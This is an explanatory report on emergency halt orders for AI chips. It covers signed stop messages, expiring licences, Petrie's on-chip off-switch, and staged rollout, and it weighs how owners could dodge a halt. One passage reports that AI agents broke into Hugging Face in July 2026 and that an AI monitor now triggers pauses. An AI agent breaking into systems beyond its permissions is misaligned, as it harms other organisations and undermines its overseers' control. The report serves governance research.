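# Emergency halt orders for AI chips and the delay of staged rollout

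## Updatable rules on AI chips and the conflict between speed and caution

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. Governments that want some control over AI tend to start with these chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons, drawn from earlier research. Outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, states can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and the work a chip does can be counted. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act already uses this unit to place extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. But developers report the figure themselves, and Ansari found no independent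 technical check on it in the EU, the US or the UK.

Export controls have a similar gap, because they govern the sale of a chip but not how its owner uses it afterwards. Several proposals would close this gap by making the chip itself enforce rules. A governed chip here is an AI chip that enforces rules someone other than its owner can set or update, and its ruleset is the rules it currently enforces. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that would need valid authorisation to run, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Ramiah and colleagues, whose work Ansari reviews, proposed a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines caps on FLOPs with licences and a registry of chips. A third proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), particularly emphasises changing the rules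 after the chips are in use.

### The flexHEG design

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that each state might accept limits on its AI work if it could check that its rivals complied. At present, checking would require states to open their secrets to those rivals, and no inspector exists whom all the major powers would trust. They therefore propose moving the inspection into the hardware, with a fully open-source design that every party can audit.

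Each AI chip would sit with its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, next to a second processor called the guarantee processor. Several AI chips could also share one enclosure and one guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so it can read all data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can also block the chip from working. It holds a private cryptographic key that it can use to certify statements about the chip's work. Guarantee processors in many enclosures could pool their records and certify, for example, that training a model took fewer than a given number of FLOPs, without revealing the exact number.

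If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a tamper-detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the private key. An optional version would also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. Petrie and colleagues keep this system entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A remote order to stop would therefore act through the guarantee processor's rules and leave the chip intact.

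Those rules are optional, since an owner could use a flexHEG only to prove things about its own work. The guarantee processor's firmware (its built-in software) could also hold a ruleset. One rule might let the chip run only near trusted landmarks. Another might require an unexpired licence for any computation above a certain size. A more ambitious rule would make the chip test a model's capabilities at intervals during training and stop once the model passed a threshold. The chip's owner alone could set and update these rules, or a quorum of states (a set number of recognised states that must agree), or someone in between.

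A digital signature is the standard way to prove that an update comes from whoever has the power to issue it. The authority signs each update with a secret key, and the guarantee processor checks the signature with the matching public key and installs only updates that pass. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, to keep chips up to date, guarantee processors might have to install a firmware update regularly, "e.g., every three months", or else block the chip from operating. The interval is programmable, so the authority could shorten it when necessary.

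They present this as a strength, and for slow-moving policy it surely is one, because a treaty can change without anyone replacing the hardware. It also means that one channel reaches every chip. Ansari observes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than a scattered design but creates a single point of failure. The scattered design, also Petrie's, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to withhold essential functions. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. This redundancy helps when one block breaks, but not when every block follows the same bad instruction. Guarantee processors running identical firmware worldwide would have the same weakness.

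### A halt order at noon

A halt order is an authorised instruction that makes governed chips stop some or all of their work. It might cover one data centre or every governed chip in the world, and it might forbid all work or only training runs above a certain size. It can be delivered as a new ruleset or by other means, such as refusing to renew a chip's operating licence. Without this signed, time-limited permission, a chip stops or restricts itself.

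A staged rollout is the usual precaution for changing software on many machines. The operator first sends the change to a small share of devices, called the canary group, and watches them for faults during an observation period. If nothing goes wrong, the operator extends the change to the remaining devices in steps, checking after each one.

Suppose a regulator learns at noon on a Monday that a company has started a training run that a treaty prohibits. Engineers write a rule that would block the run and have it signed by three o'clock. Under the normal process, a few chips get the rule that evening, more get it on Tuesday, and the last ones get it on Thursday or Friday. The company's chips may well be among the last. If the run needs only two more days, the rule will reach them after the model is finished. This is a missed halt, meaning a halt that was needed but came too late or failed.

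The regulator could instead send the rule to every governed chip at three o'clock. This would stop the run that afternoon if the rule works, but a mistake in it may stop every governed chip, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. The repair may then have to pass through the processors that the mistake disabled. Sending the order only to the company's chips would reduce the danger considerably, provided the regulator knows which chips they are.

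Speed and caution conflict because the checks that protect against a mass outage take time. In an emergency, that delay gives more time to the party the order is meant to stop.

This kind of caution protects against less than it may seem to. A false halt, meaning one that should not have happened, can come about in two different ways.

In the first case, the order was right but its code was faulty. Suppose the regulator meant to stop training runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs, but a coding error set the limit at 10²³. Staged rollout is meant to catch this kind of error. Chips in the canary group that were doing permitted work would stop, their owners would complain, and the engineers would withdraw the update before it reached other chips.

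In the second case, the code worked but the order was mistaken. Perhaps the supposed training run was a climate simulation, the informant lied, or the treaty allowed the run after all. The canary group gives no warning because the chips do exactly what the regulator ordered, so the rollout goes ahead on schedule. The delay may give the accused company time to protest and the regulator time to reconsider, but a delay without stages would do the same. Guarding against a mistaken order requires better evidence or a second party who has to agree.

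Mistaken orders are a realistic worry because a regulator would probably learn of suspicious runs from fallible evidence. Ansari reports that software classifiers have distinguished AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. If the errors fell evenly, such a classifier would mislabel about 50 of every 1,000 non-AI jobs. A regulator would presumably look at more than one classifier's output before halting anything, so 5% is not an estimate of how often halts would be mistaken. But the 95% figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Electricity use alone is even less precise, since it cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Ansari knows of no published study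 of its false alarm rate.

Some organisations already accept mistaken halts in order to act quickly. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI afterwards rewrote its emergency procedure. According to Axios, an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule is easy to defend when a mistaken pause interrupts one company's own agents for a few hours, but much harder to defend when it stops other people's chips on several continents.

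### What exists in late 2026

No regulator can send an emergency halt order to AI chips today, because FlexHEGs are still a research proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they list several unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. There is no cruder substitute either. Companies can turn off the servers they run, Axios noted in September 2026, but a powerful AI system is spread over many machines and has no single off switch. A regulator that needed an urgent halt would have to phone the company, or the cloud provider that rents it the chips, and hope for cooperation.

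Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale of how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no new research. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built. Ansari rated the monitoring mechanisms as follows.

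| Mechanism | What an authority would learn | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and hardware records | Which customers used how many chips, and for how long | Currently deployable |
| Classifying workloads by software | Whether a job looks like AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against disguised work |
| Measuring electricity use | Whether a site is doing heavy computing | Currently deployable as a coarse signal; near-term for identifying AI |
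| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order for computing time | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip itself, including flexHEG designs | How many FLOPs a chip has performed | Requires R&D |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not laboratory tests, and used the more cautious figure where sources disagreed. The methods rated ready or nearly ready monitor the chip from outside. Hardware enforcement, which a halt order needs, is among the least mature of the 20 methods. The H100 already has counters for FLOPs and memory use, but its makers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

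Ansari relies on an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanism, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to carry it. Work that began now would therefore take effect between 2032 and 2034. Putting a mechanism into every chip is practical because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few firms, and Ansari worries that this may no longer be true by then.

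Legislation is moving faster, but its goal is narrower. The main bill on the chips themselves is the Chip Security Act. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), eight members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. It would require manufacturers to include a way to verify each chip's location. The draft allows for inspections of facilities, statements from companies, or a signal from the chip when it comes online. Under one clause, the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders what a chip can do.

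The bill is close to becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The other two bills would restrict sales of advanced chips and of the machines that make them, but none of the three would give anyone the power to halt a chip.

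Even the practicality of location tracking has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 12 November MIT Technology Review published an interview with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill. According to Newsroom America's summary, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled NVIDIA's representatives saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. The evidence is therefore one legislator's memory of a conversation about finding chips, which is much easier than stopping them.

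NVIDIA's conduct since then fits Foster's account. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the US, firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it also shows customers a map of their chips, monitors the chips' health and checks their integrity cryptographically. These functions only monitor the chips. When NVIDIA first described the software, it told Reuters that neither the company nor any remote actor could disable one of its GPUs. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes the company as saying "There is no kill switch".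 NVIDIA also objects to adding a kill switch.

In spring 2025, Congressman Foster told Reuters he planned two kinds of rule, one to track chips and one to keep them from booting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. Newsroom America reports that Foster now intends to revive the licensing rule in the new year, with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. Such a law would be much closer to a halt order than anything now before Congress, since an authority that can grant a licence to operate can also withhold it.

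## How a halt order reaches a chip

An authority can try to stop governed chips remotely by sending them a signed stop message or by letting their operating licences expire. A message is faster, but only licence expiry is reliable if the owner does not want the chips to stop.

### Stop messages and expiring licences

The authority writes a halt order naming the chips and the work it covers, signs it, and sends it to the data centres concerned. Each data centre's network passes the order to its guarantee processors, which block the AI chips if the signature is valid. With a working connection, this might take seconds.

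The weak step is the data centre's network, which the owner controls. An owner who expects a halt order can filter it out or disconnect the site from the internet. The order's signature proves who wrote it but doesn't ensure that it arrives, and a chip that never receives the order keeps running as normal.

If a chip needs a licence to run, the authority can halt it by not renewing the licence. Before the licence expires, the guarantee processor produces a renewal request, which the owner's network carries to the authority, and the authority either signs a new licence or declines. If no new licence has arrived when the old one expires by the guarantee processor's own clock, the processor blocks the AI chip. An owner who cuts the connection can't receive renewals, so the chip is still blocked when its licence expires.

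Petrie and colleagues call a time-limited licence "the only reliable way" to build a remote off switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes the same argument about chips in unknown places, which may be shielded from radio signals and never connected to the internet. Petrie calls the licence-based alternative a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists such licences, under the name "offline licensing", as one defence against developers who spread a training run over many sites to avoid notice.

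The argument is sound, but it concerns hostile owners. A cloud provider that means to comply will let a stop message through, and its chips will stop long before their licences expire. An authority could therefore send a stop message to every owner it wants to halt and stop renewing their licences at the same time. Chips with cooperative owners would stop within minutes, and the rest would stop as their licences ran out.

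The two channels also fail in opposite ways. A lost stop message leaves chips running that should have stopped (a missed halt), while a lost renewal stops chips that should have kept running (a false halt). A licence system therefore makes every governed chip depend on the computers that issue the licences.

### How a licence can force an update

Refusing a licence stops a chip outright. A licence can instead require the owner to install a new ruleset, and the chip can then continue any work the new rules permit.

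An owner who dislikes an update can choose not to install it. To prevent this, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each licence state the lowest firmware version that may run. Suppose chips are running version 7, and the authority publishes version 8, which forbids a certain kind of training run. Every licence it signs after that requires at least version 8. A chip that loads one of these licences while still on version 7 will not work until its owner installs the update. If the owner doesn't load a new licence, the old one expires, so version 7 stops working within one licence lifetime either way. The update and the licence can be delivered by any route, so a data centre with no internet connection could receive both on a storage device.

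This route is no faster than refusing to renew the licence if the owner is unwilling to comply. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner with a three-month licence could ignore an update for three months.

### The delay, and the outage it allows for

Suppose every chip renews its licence at a regular interval R, and each licence lasts for a time L from issue, with L longer than R. When the authority stops renewing licences, each chip's latest licence is between 0 and R old. Chips that were about to renew stop first, after L − R, and chips that had just renewed stop last, after L. If renewals are spread evenly over time, the average time until a chip stops is L − R/2.

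If the authority's servers fail by accident, the chips also receive no renewals, and none of them stops until L − R has passed. If the servers recover before then and the chips renew at once, no chip stops. L − R is therefore both the earliest time at which a halt stops any chip and the longest failure of the licence issuer that stops none. No choice of settings can make these two times differ, because a chip receives nothing in either case.

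If licences last 90 days and renew every 30, the first chips stop 60 days after renewals cease and the last stop after 90. The issuer could therefore be unable to renew licences for nearly two months without stopping anyone's work. But a prohibited training run with two days left when renewals cease would finish 58 days before the first chip stopped.

Licences that last ten minutes and renew every five would end that run within ten minutes, with all the chips stopping between the fifth and the tenth. But any issuer outage longer than five minutes would also start to stop chips. An online service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year. If those minutes came all at once, every governed chip in the world would be idle for about 43 of them.

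The table adds two intermediate settings, and the number of renewals the issuer would have to process if there were a million governed chips.

| Licence lasts (L) | Renewed every (R) | First chips stop, and longest harmless outage (L − R) | Last chips stop (L) | Renewals for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 1 every 2.6 seconds |
| 3 days | 12 hours | 60 hours | 72 hours | 23 a second |
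| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,700 a second |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 3,300 a second |

More frequent renewal can shorten the delay only so far. If the system has to survive an outage of length T, then L must be at least T + R, so the last chip stops no sooner than T + R after a halt order. The issuer can shrink R if it handles more traffic, which brings the delay closer to T but never below it. An authority that wants its chips to survive a day-long outage therefore cannot count on a halt in less than a day.

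The average wait understates how long a halt would take to stop a violator's chips. If the issuer allows renewal on demand, someone planning to break the rules can renew every hour and will have nearly all of L left when the halt comes. So would an owner who learned of the halt in advance and renewed just before it. The authority should therefore plan on a delay of L for a determined violator. The effect of an outage still depends on L − R, because the chips of compliant owners, which renew on the ordinary schedule, would stop first.

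A single renewal can also fail, so the design has to limit the harm from one failure. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) describes a design for a chip package with its own 5G radio, which lets a verifier keep checking that the chip is in a permitted region. The verifier sends a challenge and times the reply. Each passed check gives the chip a short "execution lease". The chip stops computing when the lease lapses or somebody cuts the radio link, and resumes at the next passed check. An earlier design, PowerCATS, erased the chip's key after a failed check, which disabled the chip permanently.

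That difference matters because the timing test wrongly rejects about one honest reply in a thousand. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated 1,000 checks on each of 20 honest chips and then replayed the results under both rules. The permanent lock disabled 11 of the 20, close to the number expected from that error rate. With leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one round of checks.

The paper leaves the length of the lease to policymakers. In its replay, each passed check gave one lease, so the lease (L) lasted about one round (R) and every missed check caused a short stop. A lease of two and a half rounds would lapse only after two misses in a row, which should happen about once in a million rounds if misses are independent. However, the longer lease would also make a halt slower.

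### Three months or ten minutes

The flexHEG papers mostly assume that updates have long lifetimes, like the three months between updates in Petrie and colleagues' example. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the series, each update comes with its own lifetime. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. Later versions could have longer lifetimes as the firmware became more stable, or shorter ones if AI changed so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. A device whose update expires locks down or falls back to a restrictive baseline ruleset.

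The same paper would let some of the states that approve updates extend the current one if they cannot all agree on the next. This would also help if the normal process for issuing updates broke down. But it could undo a halt, because a state might agree to a stricter update, then secretly sign an extension of the old one and use it in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed.

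Petrie and Aarne recognise that long licences delay rule changes and that this is a reason to shorten them, but they worry that very short licences would burden operators. The burden is presumably heaviest at high-security sites with no outside connection, where staff would have to carry each licence in. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Licences could then flow in continuously, but nobody could use the link to take out model weights or other secrets.

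David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept, proposed much faster updates in *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk. He said an authority should be able to update policies "like every 10 minutes maybe", so that the system could also respond to an AI catastrophe. The authority would broadcast signed rulesets at that interval, and each chip's secure processor could receive them through a data diode.

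Dalrymple did not say what a chip should do when a broadcast fails to arrive, but whether the scheme works as an emergency brake depends on it. If the chip kept running on the last ruleset it received, the owner could avoid a halt by unplugging the receiver, and the broadcast would be no better than a stop message. So the rulesets would have to expire. If they expired after ten minutes, L would equal R and a single missed broadcast would stop every chip. A lifetime of 30 minutes would allow for a 20-minute outage. Since all the chips would have received the last broadcast together, they would also stop together, 20 to 30 minutes after the authority decided to send no more.

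Over a one-way link, the chip cannot send out a fresh challenge to prove that a ruleset is new, so it has to keep track of time itself. If the chip has no trustworthy clock, its owner could record the broadcasts and play them back later. Petrie and Aarne allow for either a secure clock or a counter of the chip's operating cycles, but they warn that with a counter, an owner could secretly leave a chip unused to save up running time. They suggest requiring reports on how much each chip has run.

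A cruder kind of expiring permission is already on the market. NVIDIA sells software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines. According to the documentation for version 14, each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server when it starts up. Without a licence, programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, slow down after 20 minutes and stop working after 24 hours. This protects NVIDIA's licence fees, but because it is software, it would do little to stop a determined owner. The slowdown before the stop would still be worth copying, because in an outage it would alert honest operators that renewals were failing while they could still get some work done.

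### Petrie's off-switch

Petrie's own design manages without a clock. Each of the thousands of security blocks on a chip runs its own small licensing system.

A block first generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it uses only once. The owner passes the nonce to the authority, which signs a licence valid for that number alone. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to a counter called the usage allowance. The counter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block authorises. When it reaches zero, the block withholds the part of the chip's work it controls, such as addition or routing data. The chip then produces faulty results even if every other block is still working.

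The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie puts the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for five years. Those figures give 3.65 trillion licences, not the 36 trillion Petrie states, so the true chance is about ten times smaller.

Because the allowance counts operations instead of hours, L and R work a little differently. A chip running at full speed uses up its allowance on schedule, but a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps it. Someone planning a prohibited run could build up a reserve by collecting licences for idle chips, unless the authority capped the total or required usage reports. A cap would also firmly limit how much computing a chip could do after a halt, which may be more useful than a firm date for stopping a training run.

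Starting from zero also means that a chip that loses power while the issuer is down cannot work again until the issuer recovers, however long its last licence had left. This would happen if a power cut hit both a data centre and the issuer. The cushion of L − R therefore protects only chips that stay switched on.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators who lose their network connection have time to set up a satellite link or physically transport the licences. The table's second row combines three-day licences with the two renewals a day in Petrie's nonce calculation. A chip would then stop between 60 and 72 hours after renewals ended, still too late to interrupt a run that needed only two more days.

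The blocks take up very little of the chip, so the larger drawbacks come from using them. Each round of renewals sends out about 10 kB of nonces, which rules out a purely one-way link. Petrie concedes that operators of isolated data centres may fear that someone could use this traffic to smuggle out secrets. The blocks could also complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, since no licence could last long enough to cover such an outage.

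Petrie would also mix several kinds of block on the same chip, in case one proved breakable. One kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to contain 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. Since every licence reveals some of the secret, these blocks would need a new licence monthly instead of daily. After 100 licences, half of the secret would be exposed, and an attacker who could try one guess a second would need about a year to forge a licence.

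The monthly blocks would not normally slow a halt, because the chip stops working as soon as the daily blocks run out. If someone broke the cryptography in the daily blocks, the monthly blocks would still provide an off-switch, but it could take a month to work.

### Shortening licences when risk rises

Long licences take too long to expire in an emergency, and very short ones expose every chip to issuer outages even in years without an emergency. A natural compromise is to issue long licences in calm times and shorter ones when the danger grows. Petrie and colleagues made the update interval adjustable for this reason.

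Shortening the licence lifetime affects only licences the authority has not yet signed. A chip with a licence valid until 31 March will run until then. The authority could send an order to ignore that date, but this would be a stop message, which the owner can block. Cooperative owners might replace their long licences early, but anyone planning to break the rules will keep theirs.

How quickly a halt takes effect therefore depends partly on the length of the warning, W. Suppose the authority switches from licences lasting L₁ to shorter ones lasting L₂, and decides to order a halt a time W later. A chip that renewed its licence just before the switch still has L₁ − W left, so the last chip stops L₁ − W or L₂ after the decision, whichever is longer. If every chip must stop within a time D of the decision, L₁ can be no longer than W + D, and L₂ no longer than D.

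With 90-day licences and two weeks' warning, the last chip would stop 76 days after the decision. An authority that expected two weeks' warning and wanted a halt within a day could not issue licences for longer than 15 days, even in calm times. The compromise suits a danger that builds up over months, such as the slow collapse of a treaty, but it is no better than long licences alone when the danger comes without warning.

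An early switch to short licences may still be worthwhile, because an authority that switches too soon can quickly reverse the decision, since every owner will gladly load a longer licence. The switch could also reveal which owners were resisting. Guarantee processors can certify which firmware they are running, and presumably they could do the same for licences. The authority could ask every owner to move to short licences at once, then give inspectors a list of those who did not to investigate. Some would have innocent reasons, such as a site with no outside connection.

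### Short-lived certificates on the web

There has been much the same argument about website certificates. A secure website sends each visitor's browser a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site for as long as browsers accept the certificate. The usual remedy is for the authority to revoke the certificate. Browsers check for revocation by consulting published lists or querying the authority's server.

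A certificate revocation is a kind of stop message, and an attacker can block it in the same way. ImperialViolet (2014), the blog of the security engineer Adam Langley, explained that an attacker must already be able to intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen key. The same attacker can usually intercept the browser's request to the certificate authority to check whether the certificate has been revoked. If the browser gets no reply and connects anyway, it accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet (2012) pointed out that such a check fails when it is needed.

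Edge, Safari and Firefox let a connection through when a certificate authority's server doesn't answer, because otherwise every server failure would cut people off from sites with valid certificates. agwa.name's *google ocsp is down*, written during a failure of one of Google's servers, says that authorities have a poor record of keeping these servers running and that firewalls often block requests to them.

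Expiry dates avoid the problem because the browser can check them without contacting anyone. In April 2025 the certificate authorities and browser makers of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets the industry's rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls it "untenable" to rely on revocation alone, and describes validity periods as "incredibly reliable". Revocation is unreliable partly because authorities do not always revoke certificates on time, even when the rules set a deadline. Twenty-five authorities voted for the change and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it.

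The new certificate limits are taking effect the same way shorter chip licences would. According to Encryption Consulting, the maximum lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days a year later, but certificates issued before each date keep their original lifetime. A site that obtained a 398-day certificate on 14 March 2026 can use it until April 2027.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has gone further by offering certificates that last only 160 hours, announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026). They omit the web addresses that browsers use to check for revocation, according to *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* by ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt. Certbot, a widely used program for obtaining certificates, renews the shortest ones halfway through their life, as Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports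 Six-Day Certs* reports. So L is 160 hours and R is 80. A thief can use a stolen key for at most 160 hours after the certificate is issued, and Let's Encrypt can be down for up to 80 hours before any certificate on that schedule expires.

Even so, these certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt does not plan to make them the default. McPherrin acknowledges that not every site has automated its renewals or would be comfortable with such a short lifetime. Their 160-hour lifetime is also almost a thousand times as long as ten minutes. The web's experience supports using expiry where messages are unreliable, but it offers little evidence that anyone could run a worldwide licensing system at the speed Dalrymple proposes.

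Chips would also be a harder case than websites. A browser enforces expiry to protect its own user, but a guarantee processor would sit in a building controlled by the person it restricts, so its expiry dates would be only as reliable as its tamper-proof enclosure. If a website's certificate authority breaks down, the site can get a certificate from another one, but a governed chip could switch to another issuer only if its designers had authorized more than one to license it.

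## What staged rollout catches and how long it takes

A new rule can reach every chip in minutes if the owners cooperate, but staged rollout deliberately delays it for most chips. Cloud companies accept this delay for almost every change they make, and some have published the details.

### From the canary group to the last stage

Amazon updates its cloud services in waves, according to an account by its engineer Clare Liguori that Amazon Web Services (2021) reprinted in comments to a US standards agency. Each wave starts with "one box", a machine or small group of machines that typically handles at most a tenth of the requests in its region. The first wave covers a quiet region, where a fault would reach few customers. The second covers a busy one, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Later waves cover several regions at once.

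After each step, software monitors error rates, response times and processor load for an observation period. The period can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests, because a fault can't appear until the faulty code runs. If an alarm goes off, the software restores the previous version, often before the on-call engineer starts to respond.

Google's *Canarying Releases* compares the canaries, the machines that get a change first, with a control group still running the old version. If the canaries fail more often over the same hours, the change is probably the cause. If both groups fail together, the cause is more likely something else, such as the network.

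A halt order is supposed to stop some chips, so the health check can't count every stopped canary as a fault. The authority would have to know what each canary was running. It would also need test jobs, because a canary group picked at random probably contains no prohibited training run, and a rule that stopped nothing would pass. Amazon and Google both run artificial workloads in their early stages, and an authority could do the same, with one job just under the limit and another just over it. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs, it would have to set the counter forward, since a thousand H100s would need about three years to do that much work.

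Reversing a faulty update is harder too. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, which makes a device refuse firmware older than a version number held in secure memory. Governed chips need it because owners could otherwise reinstall looser rules. But it also prevents the authority from undoing a faulty version 8 by sending version 7 again. The authority has to sign a version 9 that contains version 7's rules. Signing version 9 in advance would save time, but an owner who got hold of the file could use it to escape a halt that was working properly.

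### What a canary group can detect

If a fault hits a share p of all devices, the chance that n randomly chosen canaries all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears in at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that hits 1% of devices, 300 canaries give about a 95% chance. The number of canaries needed for 95% is about 3/p and hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so a fault that hits 0.1% of devices requires about 3,000.

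The table applies the formula to a million chips, with stages that reach 0.1%, 1% and 10% of them before the rest.

| Share of chips the fault hits | Chips it would stop in all | Seen among the first 1,000 | Seen among the first 10,000 | Seen among the first 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
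| 0.001% | 10 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

These numbers suggest that a fault missed in the early stages is usually too rare to do much harm. That depends on the canaries being independent random draws, the fault appearing during the observation period and somebody noticing it. Any of these conditions can fail in a real rollout.

Chips in the same data centre share cooling, networking and software settings. If a fault depends on settings that 1% of data centres use, 300 canaries in a single data centre have a 1% chance of revealing it. Spreading them over 30 data centres raises the chance only to 26%, and reaching 95% would take one canary in each of 300 data centres.

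Picking canary chips at random from everywhere would solve the sampling problem but create a worse one, because a faulty update could interrupt nearly every large training run in the world at the first stage. The chips in a large run usually work in lockstep, so one blocked chip can interrupt the whole job until the operators replace it and restart from a saved copy. If the canary group is a random 0.1% of all chips, a run on 10,000 chips will almost certainly include at least one canary. The authority would therefore have to pick whole clusters, but a thousand canaries in ten clusters may provide little more information than ten chips picked at random.

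Chips also fail for reasons unrelated to an update. Suppose 1% do so on any given day. Among 300 canaries, about three would fail without the update, and about six would fail if the update had a fault that broke another 1%. But even without a faulty update, six or more would fail by chance about one day in twelve. So the 95% is the chance that the fault occurs among the canaries, which is higher than the chance that anyone recognises it. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the fault would also stop many good updates, and an owner who disliked a new rule might trigger the alarm by faking failures.

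A canary may also miss faults if it runs at a quiet time of day, because, as Google points out, performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. Load also differs between regions. According to Kazuya's transcript *AWS re:Invent 2025*, of a talk by two Amazon engineers, the average request to Amazon's storage service, S3, is over a megabyte in its largest region and about 250 kilobytes in newer ones, so the same software on the same hardware is strained differently. Amazon therefore updates S3's largest region second, straight after a cautious rollout to the first, to find unusual cases early.

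### Faults that show too late

If only a share s of the affected canaries show the fault during the observation period, ps replaces p in the formula. For example, a bug might appear only when a chip renews its licence, which happens every 30 days. About one canary in 30 renews during a 24-hour observation period. With 300 canaries and a bug that affects 1% of chips, the chance of seeing the fault is about 10%, compared with 95% if every affected canary showed it during that period.

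Microsoft had a fault of this kind on 29 October 2025 in Azure Front Door, its service for receiving internet traffic on behalf of customers' applications at more than 210 sites around the world. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that a series of changes to customers' settings produced data that the servers couldn't handle properly. The servers loaded it and reported that they were healthy, then crashed later in a separate clean-up step. By then the data had passed the health check at every stage and spread worldwide. The system had also saved it as the "last known good" version, the copy it uses to undo bad changes.

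Microsoft needed more than eight hours to resolve the outage fully, according to The Stack's *Azure network outage*. Recovering the crashed servers took about four and a half of those hours because of a second defect. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Azure Front Door* that this defect discarded each server's stored settings, so the system had to rebuild the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers from scratch.

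Microsoft made the fault appear sooner, which was a better repair than a longer observation period, though that might also have caught it. The servers now finish processing new settings before they report success, so a crash appears within ten seconds at each stage. Each server also has an isolated process called the Food Taster, which carries no customer traffic and loads every change first. In a January 2026 drill, Microsoft gave it bad settings. It crashed and the update stopped within about five seconds, with no effect on customers.

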